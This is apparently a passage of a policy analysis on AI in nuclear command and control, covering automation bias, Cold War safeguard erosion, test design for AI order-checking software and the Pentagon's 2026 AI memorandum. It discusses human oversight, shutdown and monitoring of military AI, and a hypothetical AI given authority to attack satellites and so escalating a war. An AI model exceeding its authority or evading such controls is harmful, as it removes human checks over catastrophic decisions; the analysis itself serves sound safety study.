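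The history of false alarms supports the stricter reading. Petrov, who doubted the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, was a duty officer at a warning centre and had no authority to launch weapons. A country could have automated his job without breaking a promise to leave the launch decision to a human leader.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that American warning centres still rely on human operators to interpret information from systems that detect and track possible launches semi-automatically. She thinks AI could help these operators. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor. Agahi warns, however, that software able to recognize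 a launch may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a genuine threat.

AI can influence a president's decision long before any warning of an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander was referring to the analysis of large streams of data, and the remark does not show that AI has entered the launch process. Kimball worries that speed could endanger human oversight of war plans as well as of decisions. If software has shaped every option in the president's book of plans, the president still chooses freely, but from a list he had little part in writing. Planners can at least check these options over weeks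 or months in peacetime, time that a president in a crisis does not have.

Lin also describes a danger from AI used entirely outside the nuclear command system. In this scenario, a military fighting a conventional war gives an AI system authority to attack satellites. The satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, so the enemy takes their loss as a strategic threat. Humans on both sides still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they must do so in a more dangerous situation.

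### Will the person disagree with the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Lin expects it to make the single recommendation harder to resist.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on this tendency with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice attributed to a human analyst and others to an algorithm, and they could then change their answers.

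People's reliance on the algorithm varied with their knowledge of AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the people who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make a sceptical official too trusting, and only deeper knowledge might correct this. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge of AI instead of assigning it at random, so people who know more may differ in other ways that explain the pattern.

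The experiment differed greatly from a nuclear crisis, since the participants were ordinary adults identifying aircraft and their mistakes could not kill anyone. In the tabletop exercise by Wehsener and colleagues, players trusted human sources more than machine advice. Shanahan is as wary of leaders dismissing a correct machine assessment in favour of gut instinct as he is of them trusting a wrong one, since either error could cause a catastrophe. The evidence does not show whether a particular president would be more likely to trust a machine too much or too little.

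Even moderate deference to a machine can make a president much more likely to act on a false alarm. Suppose a president who thinks independently would reject 90 percent of the false alarms that reach him. If he instead accepts the machine's conclusion half the time, he acts on 55 percent of false alarms rather than 10 percent. If he accepts it nine times in ten, he acts on 91 percent and provides almost no protection.

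In Lin's automated chain, the president has no source of information other than the machine, so even if he is determined to question it, he cannot tell a false alarm from a real attack. If he rejects a third of its recommendations on instinct, he will tend to reject a third of the correct ones too. Training against automation bias would do little for him. He would need a second source of information, such as officers who had looked at the radar data themselves.

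Agahi draws a warning from a conventional war, the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. A strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people. The strike shows how much harm unverified intelligence can do, but it does not by itself establish that AI caused people to skip the checks.

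### Making the promise operational

Defenders of the pledges can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the pledges are a first step. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the political principle of human launch authority will mean something only if cooperative security agreements turn it into operational safeguards. Shanahan likewise treats the Biden–Xi understanding as the start of a debate.

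Shanahan proposes disclosure, mapping and red-team tests so that national leaders understand what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations before them. Leaders may have no time to ask during a crisis, so the military would have to trace these influences beforehand and keep the studies up to date. He also wants people to be able to intervene quickly when a system behaves unexpectedly. For AI agents, which can act on their own, he would require limits on what they may do as well as instructions about their task, and he expects the limits to be harder to enforce.

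The Senate committee's draft contains more detailed requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI. Pentagon policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons without clearly defining the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require the following:

- Operators can supervise a system, intervene in its work and shut it down.
- A fail-safe mechanism lets them take manual control.
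- The system gives them adequate monitoring data.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- Testers check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Most of the committee's list applies to nuclear warning, though it was not written specifically for that purpose. Operators could switch off an AI tool and assess an attack without it, and they would practise doing so. Officers could record their own reading of the sensor data before seeing the machine's, so that the president received two independent judgments. The briefing could state which parts relied on AI, what evidence contradicted its conclusion, and what would happen if the president waited. These steps take time and people, and saving both is part of the reason planners buy AI.

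Exercises could also show whether the human check still works. Suppose teams of officers catch 90 percent of staged false alarms without an AI tool and only 60 percent with it. About 32 exercises of each kind would give a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Such a test is feasible because deference to a machine, where it is a serious problem, happens often enough to measure, unlike very rare technical failures. However, officers who know they are in an exercise may be more suspicious than usual, and Shanahan cautions that no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

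The committee's draft would give the testing to a Pentagon office whose proposed budget the administration has cut by two-thirds. The testing requirement would achieve little if the office lacked the people to carry out the tests.

Another difficulty, Lin concludes, is that nobody could verify an international treaty limiting AI in nuclear command. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not software. Inspectors would have to examine the code actually running on a computer, and Lin thinks a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

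This is a serious problem for cooperative agreements, but a much smaller one for rules a country applies to itself. The United States would benefit from catching its own false alarms whether or not Russia did the same. Public rules might also calm a rival somewhat, although a suspicious one may not believe them. Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing.

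Lin points out that the value of a human check also depends on the forces the human commands. A president who fears losing his silo-based missiles has only minutes to question a recommendation. Without such missiles he would have less reason to act on a warning at all, though Lin does not say whether the United States should give them up. Congress, however, has turned a yearly requirement to deploy at least 400 of these missiles into permanent law through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The president does not have to launch them on warning, but while the plans include that option, the human in the loop may have only a few minutes to decide whether to use it.

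## Whether Cold War alerts loosened nuclear safeguards

Fear of losing missiles and bombers on the ground shaped American nuclear forces long before anyone proposed using AI in them. If the erosion argument is right, that fear should already have loosened safeguards during the Cold War, especially in a crisis. The best-documented test is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that Strategic Air Command had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready by 24 October, two days after President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba. At any moment, 65 nuclear-armed bombers were in the air. The command stayed on high alert until 24 November, weeks after the crisis had ended.

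Two books from 1993 did much to open such alerts to outside study. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, wrote *The Limits of Safety* from declassified records. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, Bruce Blair, who had served on a missile launch crew, looked for the causes of inadvertent nuclear war in the superpowers' command systems.

### The first Minuteman missiles

When the Cuban missile crisis began, the Air Force was still building launch sites for its new Minuteman missiles around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Hallsell (2022) writes in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, an account by the base's own missile wing, that the wing accepted the first group of missiles before Boeing's technicians had finished their tests. Nobody was entirely sure the system would work, but General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, ordered the wing's commander, Colonel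 Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them. Andrus's airmen had to "kluge the system", and they put the first missile on alert on 27 October.

Hallsell tells this as a success and does not mention any broken rule. But Sagan writes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that officers rigged the missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently, a serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules. An investigation followed the crisis, but someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. The public learned of the case about thirty years later, when Sagan described it at a conference. Connor's *Military \`bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* covered the talk for *The Independent* shortly before Sagan's book appeared.

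Burr writes that only a handful of Minuteman missiles were available, and that contractors had to stay at the sites to keep them on alert. But the case fits the erosion argument closely. Commanders under pressure fielded an unfinished system, people on site removed a safeguard to make it usable, and the later review did not catch them. Andrus concluded from his years in the command that "the weapon system had not yet been invented that professional Airmen could not outsmart".

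### Interceptors with nuclear weapons

The United States also planned to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers. According to the historian Christopher Bright, whose research Burr presents, air defence weapons made up as much as one-fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961. In peacetime, each interceptor squadron kept two aircraft, armed only with conventional weapons, ready to take off within five minutes. Two more aircraft with nuclear weapons were the backup, according to Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Dispersal 1961-1964*. The command also had a plan to raise its interceptors' alert status and spread them over more airfields, so that a surprise attack would destroy fewer of them.

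In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Air Defense Command sent 161 nuclear-armed interceptors to 16 airfields within about nine hours. Many were single-seat aircraft, so the two-person rule could not apply once they were airborne.

Sagan describes two occasions when this mattered. On 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The shooting set off an alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where a fault made it sound like the signal for war. Pilots were hurrying to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Two days later, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia and Soviet fighters went after it. Interceptors took off from Alaska to protect it, carrying nuclear missiles that had replaced their conventional ones because of the alert.

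No pilot is known to have tried to fire a nuclear weapon. Still, the alert had moved nuclear weapons from the backup aircraft to those most likely to fly, and left the pilots' discipline as the main barrier to unauthorised use. Outsiders did not learn this for a long time. The official historians of North American air defence wrote a separate study of the crisis soon afterwards, but gave the crisis only six of the 88 pages in their regular half-yearly history, according to the American Historical Association.

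### American weapons on allied aircraft

In Europe, safeguards had loosened over several years, not because of any single crisis. NATO wanted to be able to respond to a surprise attack, so allied squadrons typically kept four aircraft on quick-reaction alert to deliver American bombs. American law required the United States to keep custody of these weapons until hostilities began.

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries. Chet Holifield, who led the group, sent its findings to Kennedy in February 1961, warning of unauthorized use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" system of custody (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). The group wanted new devices for arming and disarming the weapons, and at least two American guards with every weapon in transit.

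Kennedy then increased both the readiness of nuclear forces and the restraints on their use. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that on 1 May 1962 officials told the committee's leaders that he had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. Five weeks later, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), he ordered coded locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American units. This was the widest of five options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The narrowest covered only Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Wiesner estimated that the widest option would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. By March 1963, the locks had "highest national priority", according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest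 National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

Wiesner expected the locks to deter troops from using the weapons without permission in a tense situation or in battle, and thought they would probably be decisive protection against a disturbed individual. He did not think they could guarantee safety if an organized group seized a weapon. He thought the hardware was too simple to make the weapons less reliable, though some people had asked whether hurriedly installed, development-quality locks would do so.

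This was also a crash programme to field equipment still under development, but here the equipment was a safeguard. Urgency can therefore lower *u* as well as raise it, if someone senior enough treats wrongful use as the urgent problem.

### A lock whose code the crews knew

Wiesner told Kennedy that the code could be held at any level of command. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks but remove much of their protection. Estimating *u* therefore requires knowing who has the code as well as whether the weapon has a lock.

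In August 1963, the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles until it had considered a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The missiles later had an unlocking code, but Blair (2015) argues that the code was no barrier before 1977, because it was eight zeros and every crew knew it. In a document prepared for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

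Blair relies on his own experience, Air Force manuals and a declassified history of Strategic Air Command. The history is the strongest evidence, because it describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the code from them and sending it with the launch order instead. A code kept beside the crew does little to stop them from launching, so the history supports Blair's main point even if he was wrong that the code was all zeros.

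The reason for the change complicates the erosion argument. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and to offset the extra work by letting one crew member sleep on duty. That weakened the two-person rule, so the command added a technical barrier. Blair says that crews had already been sleeping on duty, in violation of the rule. If so, the command replaced a rule that crews largely disregarded with a barrier they could not ignore. Blair had a long-running quarrel with the Air Force, but he quotes the official history directly.

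### Bombers in the air

Strategic Air Command kept some armed bombers in the air so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them. This made retaliation more certain without giving anyone new authority to use nuclear weapons. But it also meant more flights with nuclear weapons aboard, and so more chances for a crash to cause a nuclear accident.

In January 1961, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through the normal arming sequence as it fell, except that one switch was in the "safe" position. Investigators at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety engineering, later judged that this switch was all that "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe", according to the National Security Archive (2022). The accident was a common-cause failure, in which the break-up and fall set off several devices that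 designers had relied on to operate only in a deliberate attack. Fuller versions of the accident reports became public only in 2021.

In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain. Two years later, another B-52 caught fire and crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. In both accidents, conventional explosives in some of the nuclear bombs on board went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

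The Thule flights had begun as an extra precaution. If the early-warning radar there went silent, commanders would need to know whether its communications had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed it. The base already had sensors to detect a nuclear explosion, but Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead. These bombers were part of the airborne alert and carried nuclear weapons. Sagan points out that nobody at the Pentagon or the command's headquarters had considered that if one crashed and its bombs exploded, the explosion would look like confirmation of a Soviet attack.

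Civilian leaders ended the airborne alert in 1968, after the Thule crash. According to Sagan, Strategic Air Command still planned to send nuclear-armed bombers over Thule in a future crisis. The safeguard was therefore weakest during a crisis, when a false confirmation of attack would have been most dangerous.

### Corrections, and how long they took

Many safeguards grew stronger over time, which the erosion argument does not predict. Besides ordering coded locks and ending airborne alert, the government added a second switch to bombers so that two crew members had to confirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb. A safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member might be able to launch a Polaris submarine missile without authority. Officials outside the Navy rejected the Navy's first changes as insufficient and made it spend millions of dollars on better ones. In 1990, Defense Secretary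 Richard Cheney barred bombers on peacetime alert from carrying a short-range missile whose warhead was suspect. The following year, President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert.

Some of these corrections met resistance. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, recalled in a history used by the National Security Archive that Air Force officers bluntly told his colleagues the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974, Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed modification or retirement, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. Stevens took part in these disputes, so he may have been hard on his opponents.

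The delays varied a great deal. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe about a year and a half after the congressional visit, but airborne alert continued for seven years after Goldsboro. If Blair is right, Minuteman had no effective code for about fifteen years after it entered service. Pressure from outside the responsible military service helped in most of these cases, though budget savings prompted the Minuteman change. (The reasons why military organizations missed such dangers are a subject in themselves.)

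This history supports a narrower version of the erosion argument. The pursuit of readiness loosened particular safeguards, sometimes badly. But safeguards did not steadily decline, because people eventually noticed and corrected many of the problems.

### What the clean record can prove

No weapon is known to have produced a nuclear explosion by accident or without authorization. Waltz made a similar point against Sagan, writing of nuclear forces in their crude early stages that "all countries have so far been able to control them". He argued that states have every incentive to take good care of their weapons because an accident could bring retaliation.

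The risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion could still be worrying, even though none has happened in about 80 years. If the years are treated as independent, that record gives 95 percent confidence only that the yearly probability was below about 3.7 percent. At 3.7 percent a year, the chance of at least one such explosion in the next 50 years would be 85 percent.

The absence of a wrongful nuclear explosion during the crisis alerts of 1962 and 1973 provides almost no reassurance that such alerts are safe. If the two alerts count as independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of a wrongful explosion per alert is 78 percent. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but that judgment is based on knowledge of the weapons and crews.

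Counting individual weapons does not help either. In 1962, about 2,900 weapons spent 31 days on high alert, or roughly 90,000 weapon-days, without a wrongful explosion. The upper limit is then about one explosion per 30,000 weapon-days, and at that rate another alert of the same size would produce three explosions on average.

Near misses are more informative than the absence of explosions. Suppose an arsenal has an accident every two years that leaves only one barrier against an explosion, and that barrier fails one time in fifty. The chance of an explosion is then about 1 percent a year, and 45 percent of such arsenals would go 80 years without one. Investigators could learn how often accidents left only one barrier long before an explosion happened.

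The near misses Sagan documented are not a random sample, because he set out to find failures in a system that many people believed to be safe. A few well-documented failures are enough to refute a claim of near-perfect safety. But to show that alerts made failures more common, researchers would need to know how often similar failures happened on ordinary days.

Suppose historians know of three serious violations during a one-month alert and nine during the previous four years. The monthly rate appears to be 16 times higher during the alert. But if they searched the alert's records more thoroughly, and so found half of its violations but only 5 percent of the earlier ones, the true totals are 6 and 180. The rate during the alert is then only 1.6 times higher. Cover-ups of violations during an alert, such as the one at Malmstrom, could instead make its rate look too low.

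Serious lapses have also happened in peacetime. In 2007, the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one American base to another and left them unguarded for hours. Neither an enemy threat nor a shortage of time explains that lapse. Low readiness can lead to carelessness, so reducing alert levels does not necessarily strengthen every safeguard.

Not all of Sagan's cases concern unauthorized use. In his account of one episode, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2010), Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California during the missile crisis, then went ahead with a test launch of an unarmed Atlas missile from the same base. The Soviet Union could have mistaken the test for an attack. On 28 October, a radar operator's test tape led air defence officers to think that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Both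 episodes could have contributed to a nuclear war, but neither made unauthorized use easier.

### How far the analogy with machine learning goes

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig applies this kind of history to newer technologies. He argues that technological superiority is not the same as security, and that complex, opaque and interacting systems will produce accidents and unexpected effects even for the military that leads in building them. In his chapter of a 2019 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, John Borrie also draws lessons for automation from Cold War nuclear systems.

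Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, argues that the shift from peacetime routines to crisis deployment in 1962 quickly weakened both leaders' control of their forces, while each still believed the other was fully in control. He also warns that institutions change, so a crisis today may unfold differently. The comparison with 1962 is therefore more useful if it identifies a mechanism that could operate again.

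Alerts can loosen safeguards by rushing new systems into service. A commander who fears an attack might accept an AI warning model before its tests are complete, as the Malmstrom wing did with its missiles. The model could be harder to judge than the missiles were, because learned behaviour is hard to inspect.

Crisis exceptions to nuclear safeguards could also recur. In a crisis, a commander might well decide that the filter for forged launch orders described earlier was blocking too many genuine ones, and switch it off. Wrongful use would then be ten times as likely as with the filter on, and peacetime tests of the filter would be a poor guide to its protection when forged orders were most dangerous. Requiring approval from outside the unit would at least prevent the commander from switching it off alone.

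Errors spread differently in software than in the equipment of 1962. If each of 40 missile sites improvises its own change, with a 1 percent chance of a dangerous mistake at each, there is a 33 percent chance of at least one mistake, but it will probably affect only one site. If a central office sends the same software update to all 40 sites, with the same 1 percent chance of a mistake, there will usually be no problem, but any mistake will affect every site. The expected number of faulty sites is 0.4 in both cases, but the central update raises the chance of losing many safeguards at once. Two sites that are supposed to check each other may also share the same fault.

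Centrally controlled software is also faster to correct. Installing new locks in Europe was supposed to take about two years, while a software repair might reach a whole force in days if the systems were built for updates. Nuclear systems may not permit such quick changes, because an update channel gives intruders another way in. A hurried repair can also introduce a new fault.

Software can keep much better records of exceptions than people did in 1962. A system can log every changed setting, every skipped test and every warning that an operator overrides. An outside office can also check a program's cryptographic fingerprint, a short value computed from its code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the code. These checks would make it harder for officers to hide changes to their own system, provided they could not tamper with the log or the checking equipment.

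A log can show that an operator accepted a model's advice, but not necessarily why the model gave it. Someone with the power to act also has to read the log. Even with complete evidence, the investigators at Malmstrom might have had more trouble if their superiors had wanted the missiles on alert.

### Evidence that would help settle the dispute

Violations of safety rules are common enough to study statistically, while wrongful explosions will hopefully remain too rare. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from faulty handling equipment to deliberate rule-breaking. If a missile wing normally recorded an average of two serious violations a month, a month with six or more would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Researchers could therefore detect a large effect from an alert quickly, though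 they would have to check that people had not become better or worse at reporting violations.

Several kinds of archival record could strengthen or weaken the historical argument:

- Safety reports from the same units before, during and after the alerts of 1962 and 1973, with the rules in force at each time.
- The Malmstrom investigation file, along with any original evidence that survived the alterations.
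- Orders specifying who held Minuteman's unlocking codes before 1977.
- Comparable Soviet records, since most of the known cases are American.

For AI, the most useful evidence would be records of waivers that show which tests a military skipped, who approved skipping them, when they were due to be completed, and whether the military met that deadline. If the erosion argument is right, waivers will increase when leaders feel threatened, and many will remain in force afterwards. Evidence that reviewers refused risky waivers during crises and promptly cancelled the rest would count strongly against the argument.

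Governments could collect this evidence without publishing it, but the public has waited a long time for Cold War records. The Air Force took more than thirteen years to answer the request for its history of the missile crisis, and another five to complete its response to an appeal. If records on AI took as long to release, outsiders would be debating the safeguards of systems the military had already replaced.

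## Why military organizations notice readiness failures first

In many of the Cold War cases, people outside the responsible service had to find the danger or force the repair. One explanation is that armed forces get much better feedback about *f* than about *u*. They rehearse launch procedures constantly, and everyone taking part knows when a rehearsal fails. A lock that has stopped protecting a weapon looks the same as a working one until someone tests it. The psychologist James Reason, in *Achieving a safe culture*, repeats Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". People who see nothing go wrong assume that nothing will if they carry on as before, although preventing accidents takes continual work.

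### Fifty drills a year, thirty quiet years

Suppose a unit holds 50 launch drills a year and fails 2 percent of them. It will see about one failure a year, and has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one within three years. Each failure also leaves something to investigate, such as a dead radio or a crew that misread a message, so the unit can often fix the cause without waiting for statistics.

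After thirty years without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about one catastrophe every ten years. Nobody would accept that risk, and an observer can learn very little from the record about rates below that bound. A force that averages one catastrophe in 100,000 years would almost certainly go 30 years without one, but a force that averages one in 100 years would also do so 74 percent of the time. Someone who began with even odds on which force they were watching would end up only 57 percent confident that it was the safer one.

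Suppose a commander drops one of two required checks, with the same error rates as in the earlier arithmetic. Failed drills fall from about two a year to one. The yearly risk of wrongful use rises a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 percent, but there is still a 98 percent chance that no wrongful use occurs during a two-year posting, so the commander would probably leave with a better record.

The readiness figures are noisy. To reliably tell a 4 percent failure rate from a 2 percent one, analysts would need more than 1,000 drills under each arrangement, which would take over 20 years per arrangement. So an organization may respond to readiness figures that mostly reflect luck, while having no comparable figures on safety.

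Some readiness failures are also hidden. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes how an American Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. A timing error made the Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave the patch low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without a reboot. Nuclear forces have a similar problem, since nobody has ever practised retaliating while real warheads were landing. The asymmetry is strongest for the parts of *f* that a peacetime drill can reproduce.

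### Blame, secrecy and weak learning

Sagan adds people's interests to the statistical explanation. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* he describes "goal displacement", in which members of an organization fix on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of the larger purpose. Priorities also differ across the organization, where some senior people may put safety first while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own promotion.

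After an accident, these interests give leaders a strong incentive to blame an operator, because that clears them of responsibility and because firing someone is usually easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can. Secrecy also protects bad practice from outsiders who might object to it. Sagan makes this point about new nuclear states with covert programmes, but it applies to any arsenal whose safety records are classified. He also notes that American commands repeated many of the accident-prone operations of 1962 during the 1973 alert.

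Sagan combines this political argument with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned or readily understands, and where events follow one another too quickly to leave much time for correcting mistakes. Nuclear command systems have both features, and the speed is deliberate.

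In a passage from *The Limits of Safety* quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that political leaders had asked the officers "to do the impossible". He does not accuse the officers of incompetence. He thinks they did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

### Organizations with few accidents

The opposing school studies "high-reliability organizations", which perform better than expected. Its members point to the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records despite their very complicated equipment. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists remedies including independent backups, authority for the people closest to a problem, continuous training, learning from near misses, and simulation of possible failures.

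Sagan counters that extra backups can make a system harder to understand and hide a fault that all the backups share, and that organizations sometimes add them only to look as if they are doing something. He also argues that the politics of blame weakens learning, and that a strong shared culture can lead people to protect the organization's reputation, even through cover-ups.

Aircraft carriers provide only limited evidence about nuclear weapons, because a carrier's crew lands aircraft day after day and sees every bad landing, while the custodians of a nuclear weapon lack such frequent feedback. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability school's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But the carriers show that a military organization under heavy pressure to perform can learn about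 safety when its errors are visible.

A clean record cannot settle the dispute, because one side can attribute it to luck and the other to skill. It may even mislead. *Learning from organizational incidents* (Huber et al., 2009) examined a company with almost no recent incidents and found it poorly equipped for future risks. Its staff knew about many daily problems, often sacrificed safety to meet urgent production goals, and did not share lessons across the company. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) suggests that a system for learning from incidents could bridge the two theories. If so, much of the disagreement depends on whether people notice and report the small failures that precede large ones.

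### What acceptance tests measure

Both schools study organizations that already have their equipment. *Machine Failing* also considers the earlier role of procurement officials and contractors, and cites research on military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage. Under the usual "waterfall" method, developers finish the requirements and design before operators test the product, and by then changes are expensive. An engineering psychologist recalled that an insect landing on an early Patriot interface could have changed the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

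The study recommends earlier and repeated testing by operators. Leveson (2020), a safety engineer, distrusts development methods that start building before anyone has carefully analyzed the requirements. She also thinks AI should be kept out of NC3 because nobody can give adequate assurance for it. The two positions conflict less if operators help write the requirements. But operators mostly report what gets in their way. A tool that rejects genuine orders will annoy them every week, while one that would accept a forgery will seem to work perfectly because forgeries are rare.

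Military buyers can easily measure a machine-learning system's detection rate, speed, and availability (the share of time it works). The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also calls for systems that do not behave erratically in operational conditions. This is much harder to show in a short test, as a hypothetical program that checks launch orders illustrates.

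The program gives each order a score and accepts those above a threshold. Genuine orders average 6 and forgeries average 0, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 4 in the strict setting and 3 in the loose one. Testers try 1,000 genuine orders and 100 forgeries on the program.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine orders rejected in the test | About 23 | About 1 |
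| Forgeries accepted in the test | Almost certainly 0 | 0, with 87 percent probability |
| True chance of accepting a forgery | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 |

Testers would usually see a large improvement in readiness and no loss of safety, even though the program had become 43 times more likely to accept a forgery. This could happen even without anyone deliberately choosing a loose setting. An algorithm that minimized total errors on training examples, of which 1 percent were forgeries, would set the threshold even lower and accept about 1 forgery in 80.

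The remedy is to set a limit on accepted forgeries first and improve readiness only within it. To confirm the strict setting's error rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to stage about 95,000 forgeries and have none accepted. They could not stage that many attacks on a missile base, but software can easily generate that many forged messages. For some kinds of wrongful use, then, organizations lack feedback because of what they choose to test. Such a test would cover only the forgeries that testers had thought of and the setting they tested. *Machine Failing* cites Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in real use.

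### The January 2026 memorandum

The Pentagon's current AI strategy gives most weight to what is easiest to count. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set out the strategy in a memorandum from its secretary dated 9 January. The secretary writes that moving too slowly is a greater risk for the department than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what its designers or users intend.

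The memorandum turns this preference into several orders:

- Seven leading projects must report "deployment velocity" and operational cycle times every month.
- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must remove "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation and certification.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not in statute.
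- Officials must approach "risk tradeoffs" as if the country were at war.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how quickly it adopts technology instead of by reliability or performance. That is slightly overstated, because the memorandum also calls for measures of "mission impact" and criteria for robust experimentation. But the memorandum names no measure that counts near misses or harmful errors.

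Faster updates can also make a system safer. Faster delivery of the Patriot patch might have saved the soldiers at Dhahran. But a predecessor's safety record does not carry over to a new model. If a unit replaced its model every three months, no version would have more than three months of clean operation. That record alone could not rule out a rate of twelve catastrophes a year.

The memorandum's public text names no nuclear system, though it refers to a classified annex. The memorandum went to the commanders of all the combatant commands, including Strategic Command, and required each command to choose at least three projects to follow the leading ones. The board could not waive section 1638 because it is law. The four surety standards, however, appear in a department instruction. The memorandum does not make clear whether the board may waive such rules, and it does not show that anyone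 has tried.

The same preference has since spread within the department. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy's AI strategy repeats the sentence about speed and alignment. The strategy also proposes an "AI War Council" to approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. Deciding on exceptions in peacetime is probably better than improvising them in a crisis, if the council also tests what each exception does to *u*.

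### Inspections and pilots' reports

Nuclear units do get some clear feedback about safety. In an American nuclear surety inspection, a unit can fail because of one critical fault, however well it does otherwise. The Malmstrom missile wing failed an inspection in August 2013 because of errors in a single exercise. Commanders have good reason to fear failing, so these inspections can make a weak safeguard as visible as a failed drill.

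Inspections work best for faults that inspectors know how to look for, and people may learn to satisfy the test instead of its purpose, which Sagan would recognize as goal displacement. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test. The pass mark was 90 percent, but many officers believed their careers depended on perfect scores.

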